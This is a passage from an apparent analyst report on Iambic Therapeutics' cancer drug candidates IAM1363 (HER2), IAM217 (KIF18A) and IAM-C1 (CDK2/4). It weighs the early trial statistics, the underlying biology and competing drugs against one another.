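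The registry doesn't list the two rates or Iambic's cut-offs. Seventy-seven places split among three groups is about 26 each, so the real groups are probably close in size to the example. The choice of rates matters more than the group size. In lung cancer with a HER2 kinase mutation, the rival pill zongertinib shrinks tumours in about seven out of ten patients, so a drug could pass a test built around 10% and 30% and still give doctors no reason to prescribe it.

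### What five responses in 18 patients mean

The trial measures tumours outside the brain by RECIST 1.1, the standard rules for solid tumours. Doctors choose up to five tumours, with no more than two in any organ, and add up their diameters on a scan. A partial response is a fall of at least 30% from the starting total. For example, a patient with tumours of 40 mm and 30 mm starts at 70 mm and has a partial response if the total falls to 49 mm or less. A round tumour that loses 30% of its diameter has lost about two-thirds of its volume. Progression is a rise of at least 20% from the lowest total so far, with a minimum of 5 mm, or the appearance of a new tumour. Anything between a partial response and progression is stable disease.

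For tumours in the brain, the trial uses a related set of rules called RANO-BM. These also require shrinkage of at least 30%, but it must last at least four weeks, and the patient must not have needed more steroids or become more unwell in that time.

Advanced tumours very rarely shrink this much on their own, so the five responses are good evidence that IAM1363 works in some people, even without a comparison group. But 18 patients are too few to show precisely how often it works. The result is reasonably compatible with any true response rate from about 10% to 53% (the exact 95% confidence interval). For the brain figure, 1 of 3, the interval runs from about 1% to 91%, so it shows only that a response is possible. To measure a response rate of 28% to within ten percentage points either way, Iambic would need about 77 patients, preferably all with the same cancer.

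The 18 patients had several types of cancer. Iambic reported activity in six diseases: HER2-mutant lung and kidney cancer, HER2-positive breast and stomach cancer, and HER2-amplified lung and ovarian cancer. Only five patients had a partial response outside the brain at the higher doses, so "activity" must also include something else, such as smaller reductions in tumor size, responses at lower doses or the response in the brain. Iambic didn't break the 18 down by disease in the announcement or give a response rate for breast or lung cancer.

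It is also unclear how reliable the five responses are. Iambic reported each patient's best result, so a tumour that shrank by 35% and grew back two months later would count the same as one that stayed small for a year. In trials without a comparison group, RECIST calls for a second scan at least four weeks later to confirm a response. Iambic did not say whether it had those scans. If one of the five responses was not confirmed, the response rate would drop to 22%.

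Some of the patients who responded had previously taken trastuzumab deruxtecan and tucatinib. This may be the most encouraging detail in the announcement, because tucatinib blocks the same kinase as IAM1363. A response after tucatinib suggests that the tumour still depended on HER2 and that tucatinib had not blocked it well enough. However, some patients stop taking a drug because of side effects while it is still controlling their cancer. Iambic did not report how many of the responders had tumours that grew while they were taking tucatinib.

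### Side effects and drug levels

The trial can directly test whether sparing EGFR prevents rash and diarrhoea, by recording how many patients develop them, how severe the cases are and how many patients need a lower dose. The October 2025 announcement describes the drug as safe and tolerable but includes none of these numbers, nor how long the responses lasted. Neil Josephson, the company's chief medical officer, called the drug's safety and its behaviour in the body encouraging.

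Measuring free drug in patients' blood would help to explain the response rate. IAM1363 blocks HER2 in cells at low nanomolar concentrations, yet patients in the reported group took 960 mg a day or more, compared with 120 mg for zongertinib and 600 mg for tucatinib. A potent drug can still require a large dose if little of it enters the blood or the liver quickly destroys it. From the blood measurements, researchers could estimate whether 960 mg blocks about 90% of HER2 or closer to 99%. That difference could determine whether a tumour responds if tumours compensate by making more HER3. If the block is already nearly complete, a higher dose is unlikely to help the patients who did not respond, and Iambic would need to combine IAM1363 with another drug.

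### The combination with zanidatamab

Iambic already has one partner drug for IAM1363, the antibody zanidatamab. Iambic (2025) announced that Jazz Pharmaceuticals will provide its antibody free of charge for a group of patients with previously treated HER2-positive breast cancer. The drug database AdisInsight dates the research and supply agreement to 21 October 2025, the day after the ESMO announcement.

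Zanidatamab is an antibody that attaches to two different places on the outer part of HER2. Each antibody can link two receptors, so many together gather receptors into clusters, which the cell pulls inside and partly destroys. Zanidatamab also attracts immune cells. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in November 2024 for bile duct cancers with high levels of HER2. Patients with those cancers receive it every two weeks, which may be why the trial's newer registry entry allows 14-day cycles as well as 21-day ones.

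The two drugs could compensate for each other's limitations. The antibody reduces the number of receptors, so fewer kinases remain for the pill to block. The pill can reach the shortened receptor p95HER2, and it should enter the brain more easily than a large antibody. An older trial supports the general idea of combining such drugs. In 296 women whose breast cancer had worsened on trastuzumab, those given both lapatinib and trastuzumab lived for a median of 14 months, compared with 9.5 months for those given lapatinib alone.

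It is less certain that an irreversible pill will work as well with an antibody. In laboratory studies, lapatinib caused HER2 to accumulate on the cell surface, where an antibody can bind to it, while the irreversible drug neratinib caused HER2 to move inside the cell. If IAM1363 acts like neratinib, zanidatamab may have fewer receptors to bind to, although the loss of those receptors could itself slow the tumour.

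The results of combining IAM1363 with zanidatamab will be hard to interpret, because zanidatamab alone shrank tumours in 37% of 83 patients with various HER2-positive cancers in its first trial. If 40% of 35 patients taking both drugs responded, nobody could tell whether IAM1363 had contributed anything. A much higher rate would be more persuasive, as would responses in patients whose cancer had already grown during treatment with a similar antibody. Otherwise, Iambic would need a trial that randomly assigns patients to zanidatamab alone or with IAM1363.

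### How rival drugs have performed

The table lists the IAM1363 result alongside results from trials of other HER2 drugs. The zongertinib figures are from the Beamion LUNG-1 trial, as reported in an AACR account of previously treated patients and MD Anderson's *First-line targeted therapy shows antitumor activity in patients with advanced lung cancer* (2026), which covers untreated patients. None of these trials compared the drugs directly, and the patients differed in their cancers and in how many earlier treatments had failed.

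| Drug, given alone | Patients | Response rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM1363 | 18 with various HER2-altered cancers, heavily pretreated | 28% | 10–53% |
| Zongertinib | 75 with lung cancer and a HER2 kinase mutation, previously treated | 71% | 59–81% |
| Zongertinib | 31 with the same disease, after a HER2 antibody-drug conjugate | 48% | 30–67% |
| Zongertinib | 20 with lung cancer and a HER2 mutation outside the kinase | 30% | 12–54% |
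| Zongertinib | 74 with HER2-mutant lung cancer, untreated | 76% | 64–85% |
| Sevabertinib | 81 with HER2-mutant lung cancer, previously treated, no earlier HER2 drug | 64% | 53–75% |
| Trastuzumab deruxtecan | 102 with HER2-mutant lung cancer, previously treated | 49% | 39–59% |
| Trastuzumab deruxtecan | 184 with HER2-positive breast cancer, heavily pretreated | 61% | 53–68% |
| Tucatinib | 22 with HER2-positive breast cancer, heavily pretreated | 14% | 3–35% |
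| DZD1516 | 23 with HER2-positive breast cancer, heavily pretreated | 0% | 0–15% |

In the zongertinib rows, the same dose produced response rates from 30% to 76%, depending on the patients' mutation and earlier treatment. The difference between 28% for IAM1363 and 71% for zongertinib is therefore weak evidence about which drug is better. The 28% could be a respectable result if most of the 18 patients had breast or stomach cancer, but it would be a poor one if most had lung cancer with a kinase mutation and had never taken a HER2 drug.

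Tucatinib is the most useful precedent for breast cancer. Its 14% response rate comes from its first trial, in which patients who had already had many treatments took it alone. The drug still succeeded because its developers combined it with trastuzumab and the chemotherapy capecitabine. In HER2CLIMB, a randomized trial of 612 patients, those who received all three drugs lived for a median of 21.9 months, against 17.4 months for those who received a placebo with the other two. Among patients with active, measurable brain tumours, the tumours shrank in 47% of the 55 who took tucatinib and 20% of the 20 who did not. IAM1363 could still succeed in a combination even if its response rate alone is modest, but a large trial would have to show that the combination works.

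DZD1516, from the Chinese company Dizal, has two properties that Iambic emphasizes, selectivity for HER2 over EGFR and access to the brain, but they were not enough to shrink tumours in its first trial. The best result was stable disease, both inside and outside the brain. Its developers measured free drug in patients' spinal fluid at about twice the level in blood, which suggests that it enters the brain very well. At tolerable doses it caused no rash or diarrhoea. The patients had received a median of seven earlier treatments, and some took low doses, so the trial may have underestimated the drug. IAM1363 has shrunk tumours in its own first trial.

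The strongest competition is in lung cancer. John Heymach, a lung cancer specialist at MD Anderson, told ILCN, a lung cancer news service, that there was an unmet need for a potent pill that blocks HER2 without the side effects of blocking EGFR. Zongertinib now meets much of that need. In the main group of 75 patients, half of the responses lasted at least 14 months, and 17% of patients had severe side effects that doctors attributed to the drug. Sevabertinib, which the FDA approved in November 2025 for previously treated patients, affects EGFR more than zongertinib does. It caused diarrhoea in over 80% of patients, and 31% had severe side effects from the drug. If IAM1363 is as selective as Iambic believes, its side-effect rates should be closer to zongertinib's.

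Trastuzumab deruxtecan sets a high standard for treating breast cancer, including tumours in the brain. In the DESTINY-Breast12 trial, it shrank brain tumours in 72% of the 138 patients who had measurable ones, even though antibodies are too large to cross an intact blood-brain barrier easily. Brain penetration alone will therefore not make IAM1363 the better choice. A pill could still be safer. In the trial of 184 patients in the table, about 14% developed lung inflammation after receiving trastuzumab deruxtecan, and four died of it.

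### Patients who still lack a good option

These results leave several groups of patients who could benefit from another HER2 drug. The largest is probably people whose HER2-positive breast cancer has grown despite both trastuzumab deruxtecan and tucatinib, and those whose cancer has reached the brain could especially benefit. They can still receive other antibodies with chemotherapy, but responses tend to be less frequent and shorter with each new treatment. The reports of responses to IAM1363 after those two drugs are most relevant to this group.

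In lung cancer, the need for better drugs is shifting to later stages of treatment. As more patients take zongertinib, a selective HER2 pill, as their first treatment, more of those who enter the IAM1363 trial will have tumours that have already survived it. IAM1363 binds a different shape of the kinase, so it might work against some resistant tumours, but Iambic has not reported a response in a patient who had taken zongertinib. Patients with mutations outside the kinase domain also need a better drug, since only 6 of 20 responded to zongertinib.

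Iambic somewhat overstates the need in other cancers. The company lists HER2-amplified lung and ovarian cancers among diseases with no approved HER2 pill or antibody, but that wording leaves out antibody-drug conjugates. In April 2024 the FDA approved one of these, trastuzumab deruxtecan, for previously treated solid tumours of any type that show the highest level of HER2 protein, if the patient has no satisfactory alternative. Many HER2-amplified tumours meet that standard. The need is clearer in Iambic's third example, HER2-mutant kidney cancer, because mutant tumours may have normal amounts of HER2 and so not qualify for the drug. The disease is also rare, so even a small trial would recruit slowly.

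Iambic will soon have to choose among these groups. According to pharmaphorum's *Iambic files IPO after signing up AbbVie as new partner* (2026), the company aims to start a registrational trial, one designed to support an application for approval, in 2027. Zongertinib and sevabertinib each won accelerated approval based on response data from about 70 patients with a single disease, without a comparison group. IAM1363 could seek approval the same way, but in previously treated HER2-mutant lung cancer it would compete with pills that shrink tumours in roughly two-thirds of patients. In breast cancer after trastuzumab deruxtecan and tucatinib, a lower response rate could still be valuable if the responses last.

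## IAM217: blocking KIF18A in cells with unstable chromosomes

Iambic has reported no patient results for IAM217 and has released little laboratory data. The case for the drug rests on experiments with its target, KIF18A, and on trials of rival drugs that block the same protein. In ovarian cancer, two of these rival drugs have shrunk tumours in roughly one patient in seven. Nearly all the patients who responded had tumours with high levels of the protein p16, so IAM217's chances of success depend partly on choosing the right patients.

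### How KIF18A steadies chromosomes

Before a cell divides, it copies each chromosome and keeps the two copies joined. It then builds a spindle, a set of protein fibres called microtubules that extend from opposite poles of the cell. The fibres attach to protein patches on the chromosomes, called kinetochores, so that the two copies in each pair are attached to opposite poles. When all the pairs have lined up in the middle, the fibres pull the copies apart, and each daughter cell gets a complete set.

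Microtubules keep growing and shrinking, which makes the chromosomes swing back and forth. KIF18A damps these swings. It is a kinesin, a motor protein that uses ATP to walk along microtubules. It gathers at the fibre ends nearest the chromosomes and slows the fibres' growth and shrinkage. A long fibre collects more KIF18A than a short one, so the damping is strongest on chromosomes that have drifted far from their pole.

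A safety mechanism called the spindle assembly checkpoint delays separation until every chromosome has attached. An unattached kinetochore produces a signal that blocks the anaphase-promoting complex (APC/C), the group of proteins that triggers separation. A single unattached chromosome can delay the separation of all the others. If the delay lasts many hours, the cell may die or leave division with the wrong number of chromosomes.

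Healthy cells mostly tolerate the loss of KIF18A. Their chromosomes line up badly, but division takes nearly the normal time, according to *KIF18A Maintains Kinetochore-Microtubule Attachments in CIN Cells by Limiting Microtubule Polymerization*. The cells also form more micronuclei, small packets of DNA outside the main nucleus. Mice without working KIF18A survive, but they grow slowly early in life and the males are sterile.

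### Why some cancer cells die without it

Many tumours have chromosomal instability, meaning their cells often gain or lose whole chromosomes when they divide. Microtubules in these cells also tend to grow faster than in healthy cells, so the cells need more damping. *Chromosomally unstable tumor cells specifically require KIF18A for proliferation* reports that unstable cells without KIF18A slowed or stalled during division, and the structures at their spindle poles broke apart. Stable cells with close to the normal 46 chromosomes did not have these problems.

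*Homing in on genomic instability as a therapeutic target in cancer* describes how two groups identified KIF18A by searching through thousands of genes. Cohen-Sharir and colleagues measured aneuploidy, an abnormal number of chromosomes or chromosome arms, in a public collection of cancer cell lines. They then looked for genes that aneuploid lines needed more than other lines did, and KIF18A ranked near the top. They also made aneuploid cells by stopping nearly normal cells from splitting in two. The new cells had abnormal spindles and less KIF18A than their parent cells, which suggests that cells become vulnerable to losing KIF18A after gaining extra chromosomes.

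Quinton and colleagues studied whole-genome doubling, which leaves a cell with twice its usual set of chromosomes. Using data on about 600 cancer cell lines, they found that cells with doubled genomes needed KIF18A to survive, while the others could largely do without it.

In *Small-molecule inhibition of kinesin KIF18A reveals a mitotic vulnerability*, researchers at the drug company Amgen used short pieces of RNA to stop nine breast and ovarian cell lines from making KIF18A, and counted the cells after 96 hours. They classed a line as sensitive if its growth fell by more than half. Four lines were sensitive: HCC-1806, MDA-MB-157 and BT-549, from triple-negative breast cancers, and OVCAR-3, from an ovarian cancer. Growth slowed only modestly in normal breast cells and in cancer lines where TP53, a gene that normally stops damaged cells from dividing, was intact or missing.

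Only three of the four sensitive lines had doubled genomes, so doubling is a useful guide to sensitivity but not a requirement. All four have changes that affect Rb, a protein that keeps cells from starting to divide. BT-549 lacks working Rb, and the other three have extra copies of CCNE1, whose protein helps to switch Rb off. This pattern matches what Volastra Therapeutics, a New York company, later found in patients.

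The Amgen team also made small molecules that block KIF18A. These shrank human ovarian and triple-negative breast tumours in mice at doses the animals tolerated, and did little harm to human bone marrow cells in culture. Marrow cells divide rapidly, and damage to them has limited the dose of many earlier drugs that interrupt cell division.

### Unstable cells that survive

Only some cell lines with unstable chromosomes are sensitive to losing KIF18A, partly because their checkpoints differ in strength. To be vulnerable, a cell has to detect its loose chromosomes and stop dividing. If its checkpoint is weak, it may go on dividing with chromosomes out of place.

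*Spindle Assembly Checkpoint Competency Determines Sensitivity to KIF18A Inhibition* shows that small cell lung cancer cell lines differ in their sensitivity to AM-9022, one of Amgen's KIF18A inhibitors. After 72 hours at 40 nM, sensitive H841 cells covered 46% of the dish, compared with 74% without the drug. The IC50 for their survival was 32 nM. DMS 53 cells grew almost normally even at the highest concentration.

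A second influence is the strength of the APC/C. For *Weakened APC/C activity at mitotic exit drives cancer vulnerability to KIF18A inhibition*, researchers disabled genes one at a time across the genome of OVCAR-8, a partly sensitive ovarian cancer line, then added a KIF18A inhibitor. Losing the checkpoint gene MAD1 made cells resistant to the drug, while losing parts of the APC/C, or an enzyme that works with it called UBE2S, made them much more sensitive. When the APC/C is already weak, the signal from a few loose chromosomes may be enough to hold the cell in mitosis until it dies.

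These results suggest that a tumour might become resistant if cells with a weaker checkpoint survive treatment and multiply. But Cohen-Sharir and colleagues found that aneuploid cell lines depend heavily on two core checkpoint genes, BUB1B and MAD2, so losing too much of the checkpoint might harm the tumour. It is not yet known whether partial loss is enough to make the drugs fail in patients.

### What Iambic has disclosed about IAM217

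Iambic describes IAM217 as an allosteric inhibitor, which means that it attaches away from the site where KIF18A binds ATP. Humans have about 45 kinesins with similar ATP sites, so a drug that binds elsewhere is more likely to spare the other kinesins. Iambic has not specified where IAM217 binds, but a likely site is beside a stretch of the protein called the alpha-4 helix, close to where KIF18A grips the microtubule. *Identification of the KIF18A alpha-4 helix as a therapeutic target* proposes this site for other KIF18A inhibitors.

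Allosteric binding can also help a drug work inside cells, where ATP is plentiful. For a drug that competes with ATP, the IC50 rises with the amount of ATP present:

IC50 = *K*i × (1 + ATP concentration / *K*m)

Here *K*i is the drug's binding constant, and *K*m is the ATP concentration at which the motor runs at half speed. If a cell contains 2 millimolar ATP and *K*m is 0.05 millimolar, a drug that competes with ATP would have an IC50 41 times its *K*i. A drug that binds equally well with or without ATP has an IC50 equal to its *K*i, however much ATP the cell contains.

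Iambic also claims "a clean DDI [drug-drug interaction] profile". Liver enzymes break down most small molecules, and a drug that blocks or stimulates those enzymes can change the level of another drug in the blood. This could matter for IAM217 because patients with tumours in the brain often take the steroid dexamethasone, and some take medicines for seizures. Doctors may also want to combine a KIF18A inhibitor with taxanes, a family of chemotherapy drugs that the same liver enzymes break down.

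Iambic's main argument for IAM217 over rival drugs is that it enters the brain. The company sees an opportunity to show strong activity in patients whose cancer has spread there. Most nerve cells never divide, so blocking a motor used in cell division should do them little harm. Iambic plans to guide development in breast, ovarian and other cancers with a biomarker, a measurable feature of the tumour that predicts response, but has not said which one.

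Iambic presented a poster on its KIF18A work at the AACR meeting in April 2025, listed on its website as *A Novel KIF18A Inhibitor for Targeting Chromosomal Instability in Cancer* (2025). A day later, an item in BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Iambic Therapeutics Inc.'* reported that the company had synthesized KIF18A inhibitors for treating cancer. Such reports usually draw on patent applications, which tend to cover many related compounds. The item does not identify any of the inhibitors as IAM217.

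Iambic's website gives no IC50 for IAM217, no selectivity over other kinesins and no tumour measurements from animals, and no journal article on it appears to have been published. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot compare it with the inhibitors already in trials or judge whether enough free drug reaches the brain to block KIF18A there.

Its regulatory status is also uncertain. If Iambic filed the IND on 5 October 2026, a date that nexi.fund attributes to the prospectus, the FDA's review period ended on 4 November. Since then, no one has publicly reported that the IND took effect, that the FDA imposed a hold, or that a patient has taken the drug. Iambic still describes the molecule as on its way to becoming "a clinical-stage candidate", so it is safest to treat IAM217 as untested in people.

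### What rival drugs have done in patients

Volastra has the two most advanced KIF18A inhibitors. It discovered VLS-1488 itself and took over sovilnesib, formerly AMG 650, from Amgen. The FDA has given both drugs Fast Track status for ovarian cancer that no longer responds to platinum chemotherapy. Fast Track allows more frequent contact with the agency. It requires a serious disease and a plausible benefit, but does not mean that a drug works.

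Amgen's departure is a reason for some caution. The company completed a first trial of sovilnesib in 66 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study of AMG 650 in Adult Participants With Advanced Solid Tumors*, but gave up the drug before disclosing any results. In Oncology Pipeline's *Volastra vies for the next big synthetic lethality target*, Volastra's medical chief at the time attributed this to routine changes in priorities at large companies. That may be true, but he had an interest in defending the drug. Volastra began another trial of sovilnesib in early 2024.

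The first detailed results for VLS-1488 came in 2025. Clinical Trials Arena reported that of 17 patients with advanced high-grade serous cancer, the most common form of ovarian cancer, seven had some tumour shrinkage and three had partial responses. Five were still taking the drug. The response rate of 18% has an exact 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 43%. Most patients had cancer that resisted platinum chemotherapy, so even a modest response rate could be useful, but the interval includes rates too low to justify developing the drug further.

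The safety results are more consistent. Patients took between 50 and 800 mg without side effects severe enough to stop the investigators from raising the dose, according to MedPath's *Volastra's Novel KIF18A Inhibitor Shows Promising Results in Ovarian Cancer Patients*. Fewer than 45% had any side effect that doctors attributed to the drug. Clinical Trials Arena reports that none of these was above grade 3, the grade for severe but not immediately life-threatening side effects. By January 2026, more than 120 patients had taken VLS-1488, still without a dose-limiting side effect, according to a company statement that 1stOncology reprinted.

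This supports the prediction from mice and bone marrow cells that healthy tissue can function without KIF18A. A less favourable possibility is that the gut stops absorbing more drug as the dose rises, so patients never absorb enough to cause harm. Volastra reports that the drug's effect increased clearly with dose, which makes that less likely. Measuring how fully the drug blocks KIF18A in patients' tumours would settle the question.

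Other companies are also developing KIF18A inhibitors. Accent Therapeutics is testing ATX-295 in ovarian, triple-negative breast and other cancers. Accent Therapeutics (2026) announced in May that it would present the trial's design at a cancer conference, and Drug Discovery News noted that the company had released no efficacy data. Genhouse Bio, a Chinese company, has also begun testing a KIF18A inhibitor in people, and BioWorld lists earlier-stage compounds from Aurigene Oncology and Nanjing Synnocare.

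| Drug | Company | Stage | Tumour responses in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLS-1488 | Volastra | Phase 1/2, more than 120 patients treated by January 2026 | 3 of 17 patients with ovarian cancer in the 2025 report |
| Sovilnesib | Volastra, originally Amgen | Phase 1 complete; Phase 1b began in early 2024 | Included with VLS-1488 in a study of p16 |
| ATX-295 | Accent Therapeutics | Phase 1/2, enrolling | None disclosed as of May 2026 |
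| IAM217 | Iambic | IND reportedly filed in October 2026 | None |

### A test that may identify the right patients

In April 2026 Volastra released a much larger analysis, *KIF18A Inhibition as a Therapeutic Strategy in Cancers with Rb Pathway Inactivation*. Bakhoum, Bowler and colleagues examined stored tumour samples from 79 patients with high-grade serous ovarian cancer who had taken either VLS-1488 or sovilnesib. They stained the samples for p16, which pathologists already measure routinely in other cancers.

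High p16 is a sign that Rb has stopped working. Normally p16 restrains two kinases, CDK4 and CDK6, that switch Rb off, and active Rb in turn keeps p16 production low. When a cell loses Rb, p16 builds up but has nothing left to protect. (One line of Volastra's announcement calls the marker "p16 loss", but the patients who benefited had high p16.)

| | High p16 | Low p16 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 36.0% | 2.2% |
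| Median time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 24.3 weeks | 7.9 weeks |

The percentages fit 9 responses among 25 patients with high p16 and one among 45 or 46 with low p16. That makes about 10 responses in 70 patients overall, or 14%. The true response rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57% in the high-p16 group and up to about 12% in the low-p16 group, so the two ranges don't overlap. Doctors in such trials often do the first follow-up scan at around eight weeks, so many patients with low p16 had probably got no benefit by then.

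Laboratory results support the link. Bakhoum and colleagues found that cancer cell lines with a disabled Rb pathway were more sensitive to KIF18A inhibitors in three datasets, each from a different inhibitor. Sensitive cells had a strong checkpoint signal and stalled for a long time during division, and weakening the checkpoint made them resistant. These results agree with the experiments in lung and ovarian cells and with the four sensitive lines in Amgen's panel.

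The patient findings still need to be tested in a new trial. The researchers looked back at patients who had already been treated, and had no comparison group. Several of the researchers work for Volastra, including Samuel Bakhoum, its co-founder and chief scientific officer. Earlier research linked loss of Rb to unusually long survival in this kind of ovarian cancer, so some patients with high p16 might have gone longer without their cancer growing whatever treatment they received. This is less of a concern for the response rates, because advanced tumours rarely shrink on their own.

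Volastra estimates that the Rb pathway is inactive in about 15% of human cancers. Accent has chosen a different marker, whole-genome doubling, and is training software to recognize it in ordinary microscope images of tumours. The two tests would select partly overlapping groups of patients. So far only p16 has been linked to responses in people.

### What IAM217 would have to do better

For ovarian cancer, a useful standard is MIRASOL, a randomized trial of the antibody-drug conjugate mirvetuximab soravtansine in patients with platinum-resistant cancer and high levels of the drug's target. Tumours shrank in 42% of patients given mirvetuximab and 16% of those given ordinary chemotherapy. The response rate for KIF18A inhibitors was 14% without selection by p16, no better than chemotherapy, and 36% with selection, which approaches the figure for mirvetuximab. The time before the cancer grew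 in the selected patients was also about the same as with mirvetuximab, at five and a half months. The comparison is rough because patients differed between the trials, but it suggests that a KIF18A inhibitor given alone needs a biomarker to compete.

Iambic can learn from Volastra's results before it chooses one. If IAM217 worked as well as the two rival drugs, Iambic could expect three or four responses among 25 patients with ovarian cancer enrolled regardless of p16, and nine if all 25 had high p16. Iambic has set aside $15 million for the whole Phase 1/2 trial, and this difference could determine whether the result is clear enough to attract more money.

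Volastra has a long lead in ovarian cancer. It planned to start combining a KIF18A inhibitor with chemotherapy in early 2026, after finding that its drug and taxanes together killed more cancer cells than expected from their separate effects. It also expected to talk to the FDA in the second half of the year about trials that could support approval. To displace VLS-1488, IAM217 would need to have a higher response rate, produce longer responses or be easier to combine with other drugs. It has little room to compete on side effects, given VLS-1488's safety record.

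Brain penetration gives Iambic a better opportunity in triple-negative breast cancer than in ovarian cancer. Roughly a third of patients with metastatic triple-negative breast cancer develop brain metastases, compared with only a few percent of patients with ovarian cancer. But the published response rates for KIF18A inhibitors come from ovarian cancer, so in breast cancer Iambic would be testing both whether blocking KIF18A works in patients and whether IAM217 reaches tumours in the brain. A small group could give an early answer. If IAM217 shrank brain tumours in 20% of breast cancer patients with brain metastases, treating 14 would give a 96% chance of seeing at least one response.

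## IAM-C1: blocking CDK2 and CDK4 while sparing CDK6

IAM-C1 is the least advanced of the three candidates. Nobody has publicly reported an IND, a trial or a treated patient for the drug, and Iambic has released no results from cells or animals. The case for it rests on the biology of its targets and on trials of rival drugs that block one or both of them.

### How a cell commits to copying its DNA

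Before a cell copies its DNA, it has to disable Rb, a protein that keeps the cell from starting to divide. Rb does this by binding to E2F, a group of proteins that switch on the genes for DNA copying. The kinases CDK2, CDK4 and CDK6 weaken this binding by attaching phosphate groups to Rb. Each kinase needs a partner protein called a cyclin, and the cell controls the kinases partly by making or destroying their cyclins.

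1. A growth signal prompts the cell to make cyclin D, which activates CDK4 and CDK6.
2. These two kinases attach the first phosphates to Rb, which releases some E2F.
3. The free E2F switches on many genes, including the ones for cyclin E.
4. Cyclin E activates CDK2, which attaches more phosphates to Rb and releases more E2F.

The last two steps form a loop. Once the loop can sustain itself, the cell usually goes on to copy its DNA even if the growth signal stops.

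In HR+/HER2- breast cancer, the growth signal is often oestrogen, which raises cyclin D1 production. Doctors therefore begin with hormone therapy, which lowers oestrogen or blocks its receptor. *Targeted Therapies for Each Subtype of Breast Cancer* (Liu, Peng et al., 2026) reports that about 30–50% of patients with hormone-driven tumours become resistant to hormone therapy. CDK4 and CDK6 remain active in resistant tumours, so blocking them can still stop the cells from dividing.

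### What the approved drugs achieve

Several CDK4/6 inhibitors are on the market, and doctors usually combine them with hormone therapy. The table shows four used as a first treatment for advanced disease, each with a drug that stops the body from making oestrogen. The times are from Liu and colleagues. The same trials provide the rates of severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. The developers measured the IC50s on purified proteins.

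| Drug | IC50 for CDK4 | IC50 for CDK6 | Median time before the cancer grew or the patient died, with and without the drug | Severe neutropenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalpiciclib | 12 nM | 10 nM | 30.6 and 18.2 months | 86% |
| Palbociclib | 11 nM | 16 nM | 24.8 and 14.5 months | 66% |
| Ribociclib | 10 nM | 39 nM | 25.3 and 16.0 months | 59% |
| Abemaciclib | 2 nM | 10 nM | 28.2 and 14.8 months | 24% |

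All four drugs delayed the cancer's progression by nine months or more. Neutropenia was less common with the drugs that favour CDK4 over CDK6, which is consistent with Iambic's argument for sparing CDK6. But four drugs are too few to prove the link, and they differ in other ways. For example, abemaciclib causes much more diarrhoea than the others, which limits the dose patients can take.

Doctors now also give ribociclib and abemaciclib after surgery to people with a high risk of relapse, so more patients whose cancer returns will already have taken a CDK4/6 inhibitor. A new drug will have to work in tumours that have survived one.

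### How tumours escape

A drug that blocks only CDK4 and CDK6 loses much of its effect if the tumour makes more cyclin E, because CDK2 can then disable Rb with little help from those two kinases. PALOMA-3, a trial of palbociclib in patients whose cancer had grown during hormone therapy, provides some evidence of this in people. Palbociclib extended the median time before the cancer grew from 4.8 to 14.1 months in patients whose tumours had low activity of the cyclin E1 gene, CCNE1, but only from 4.0 to 7.6 months in those with high activity.

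Tumours have other ways to escape. Some lose Rb, the brake on cell division that CDK4 and CDK2 release. In PALOMA-3, new Rb mutations appeared in about 5% of the patients tested after palbociclib. Other tumours switch on growth pathways such as PI3K, and some make much more CDK6. IAM-C1 should help against extra cyclin E, but it is unlikely to help much against Rb loss, and extra CDK6 could be a particular problem because the drug spares CDK6.

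As an example with invented numbers, suppose CDK4 supplies 55 units of activity against Rb, CDK2 supplies 30 and CDK6 supplies 15, and the cell divides if at least 50 of these 100 units remain. Suppose also that each drug blocks 90% of the activity of each kinase it targets and nothing else.

| Tumour cell | Activity left with a CDK4/6 inhibitor | Activity left with a CDK2/4 inhibitor |
|---|---|---|
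| Original cell | 37, stops dividing | 24, stops dividing |
| CDK2 activity doubles because of extra cyclin E | 67, divides | 27, stops dividing |
| CDK6 activity triples | 40, stops dividing | 54, divides |

A large excess of CDK6 can also make real tumours resistant to the approved drugs. A drug that spares CDK6 would probably stop working sooner in such a tumour, so doctors might need to test for high CDK6 before prescribing IAM-C1.

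In laboratory studies, many cells resumed phosphorylating Rb within hours of receiving a CDK2 inhibitor alone, because CDK4 and CDK6 compensated for CDK2. Blocking CDK2 and CDK4 together could therefore prevent each from compensating for the other, if CDK6 doesn't compensate for both.

### Why CDK6 matters in the blood

Bone marrow produces many billions of blood cells a day, and the young cells there rely heavily on CDK6. Approved CDK4/6 inhibitors mostly pause these cells without killing them, so neutrophil counts recover when treatment stops. Patients usually take palbociclib or ribociclib for three weeks and then stop for a week, during which the tumour may start growing again. A drug that spares CDK6 could in principle be taken every day, at a dose that blocks CDK4 more completely.

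Experiments in mice support the idea. Mice lacking CDK6 survive with mild blood defects, and those lacking CDK4 survive but are small and often diabetic. Mice lacking both die before birth of severe anaemia. Blood production can therefore continue without CDK4 as long as CDK6 remains. When researchers removed CDK2 from adult mice that already lacked CDK4, most tissues kept renewing themselves normally.

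This is encouraging for IAM-C1, but blocking a kinase is different from removing it, because a blocked kinase can still bind its cyclin and a drug may hit other proteins. The diabetes in mice without CDK4 is also a reason to monitor patients' blood sugar, though diabetes has not been a common problem with approved CDK4/6 inhibitors.

### Tumours with extra copies of CCNE1

Iambic also intends to use IAM-C1 against tumours with CCNE1 amplification. About a fifth of high-grade serous ovarian cancers have it, as do some stomach, womb and triple-negative breast cancers. In ovarian cancer, it often accompanies resistance to platinum chemotherapy, so patients need new options.

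CDK2 is the more important target in these tumours. Cyclin E keeps it active whether or not CDK4 is working, so blocking CDK4 may add side effects with little benefit. IAM-C1 would also compete here with drugs that block only CDK2. The best argument for IAM-C1 would be the laboratory evidence that CDK4 and CDK6 can take over CDK2's role.

The same patients may be candidates for IAM217, since most of the sensitive cell lines in Amgen's KIF18A experiments had the same amplification. The two drugs might not combine well, because a KIF18A inhibitor harms cells while they are dividing and IAM-C1 is meant to stop cells before they divide.

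### What Iambic has disclosed

Iambic describes IAM-C1 as a small molecule with "a differentiated selectivity profile", designed to target CDK2 and CDK4. The company expects it to be more active and better tolerated than CDK4/6 inhibitors, with longer-lasting benefit. Iambic has not published the IC50s, mouse tumour measurements or safety data that outsiders would need to judge these expectations.

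Even the claim that the drug spares CDK6 comes without a number. Fierce Biotech's *Iambic ups rhythm in AI-enabled race to clinic*, a report on the company's October 2023 financing, states the claim most clearly. It says Iambic believed this selectivity could reduce some dose-limiting side effects and counter resistance to existing drugs.

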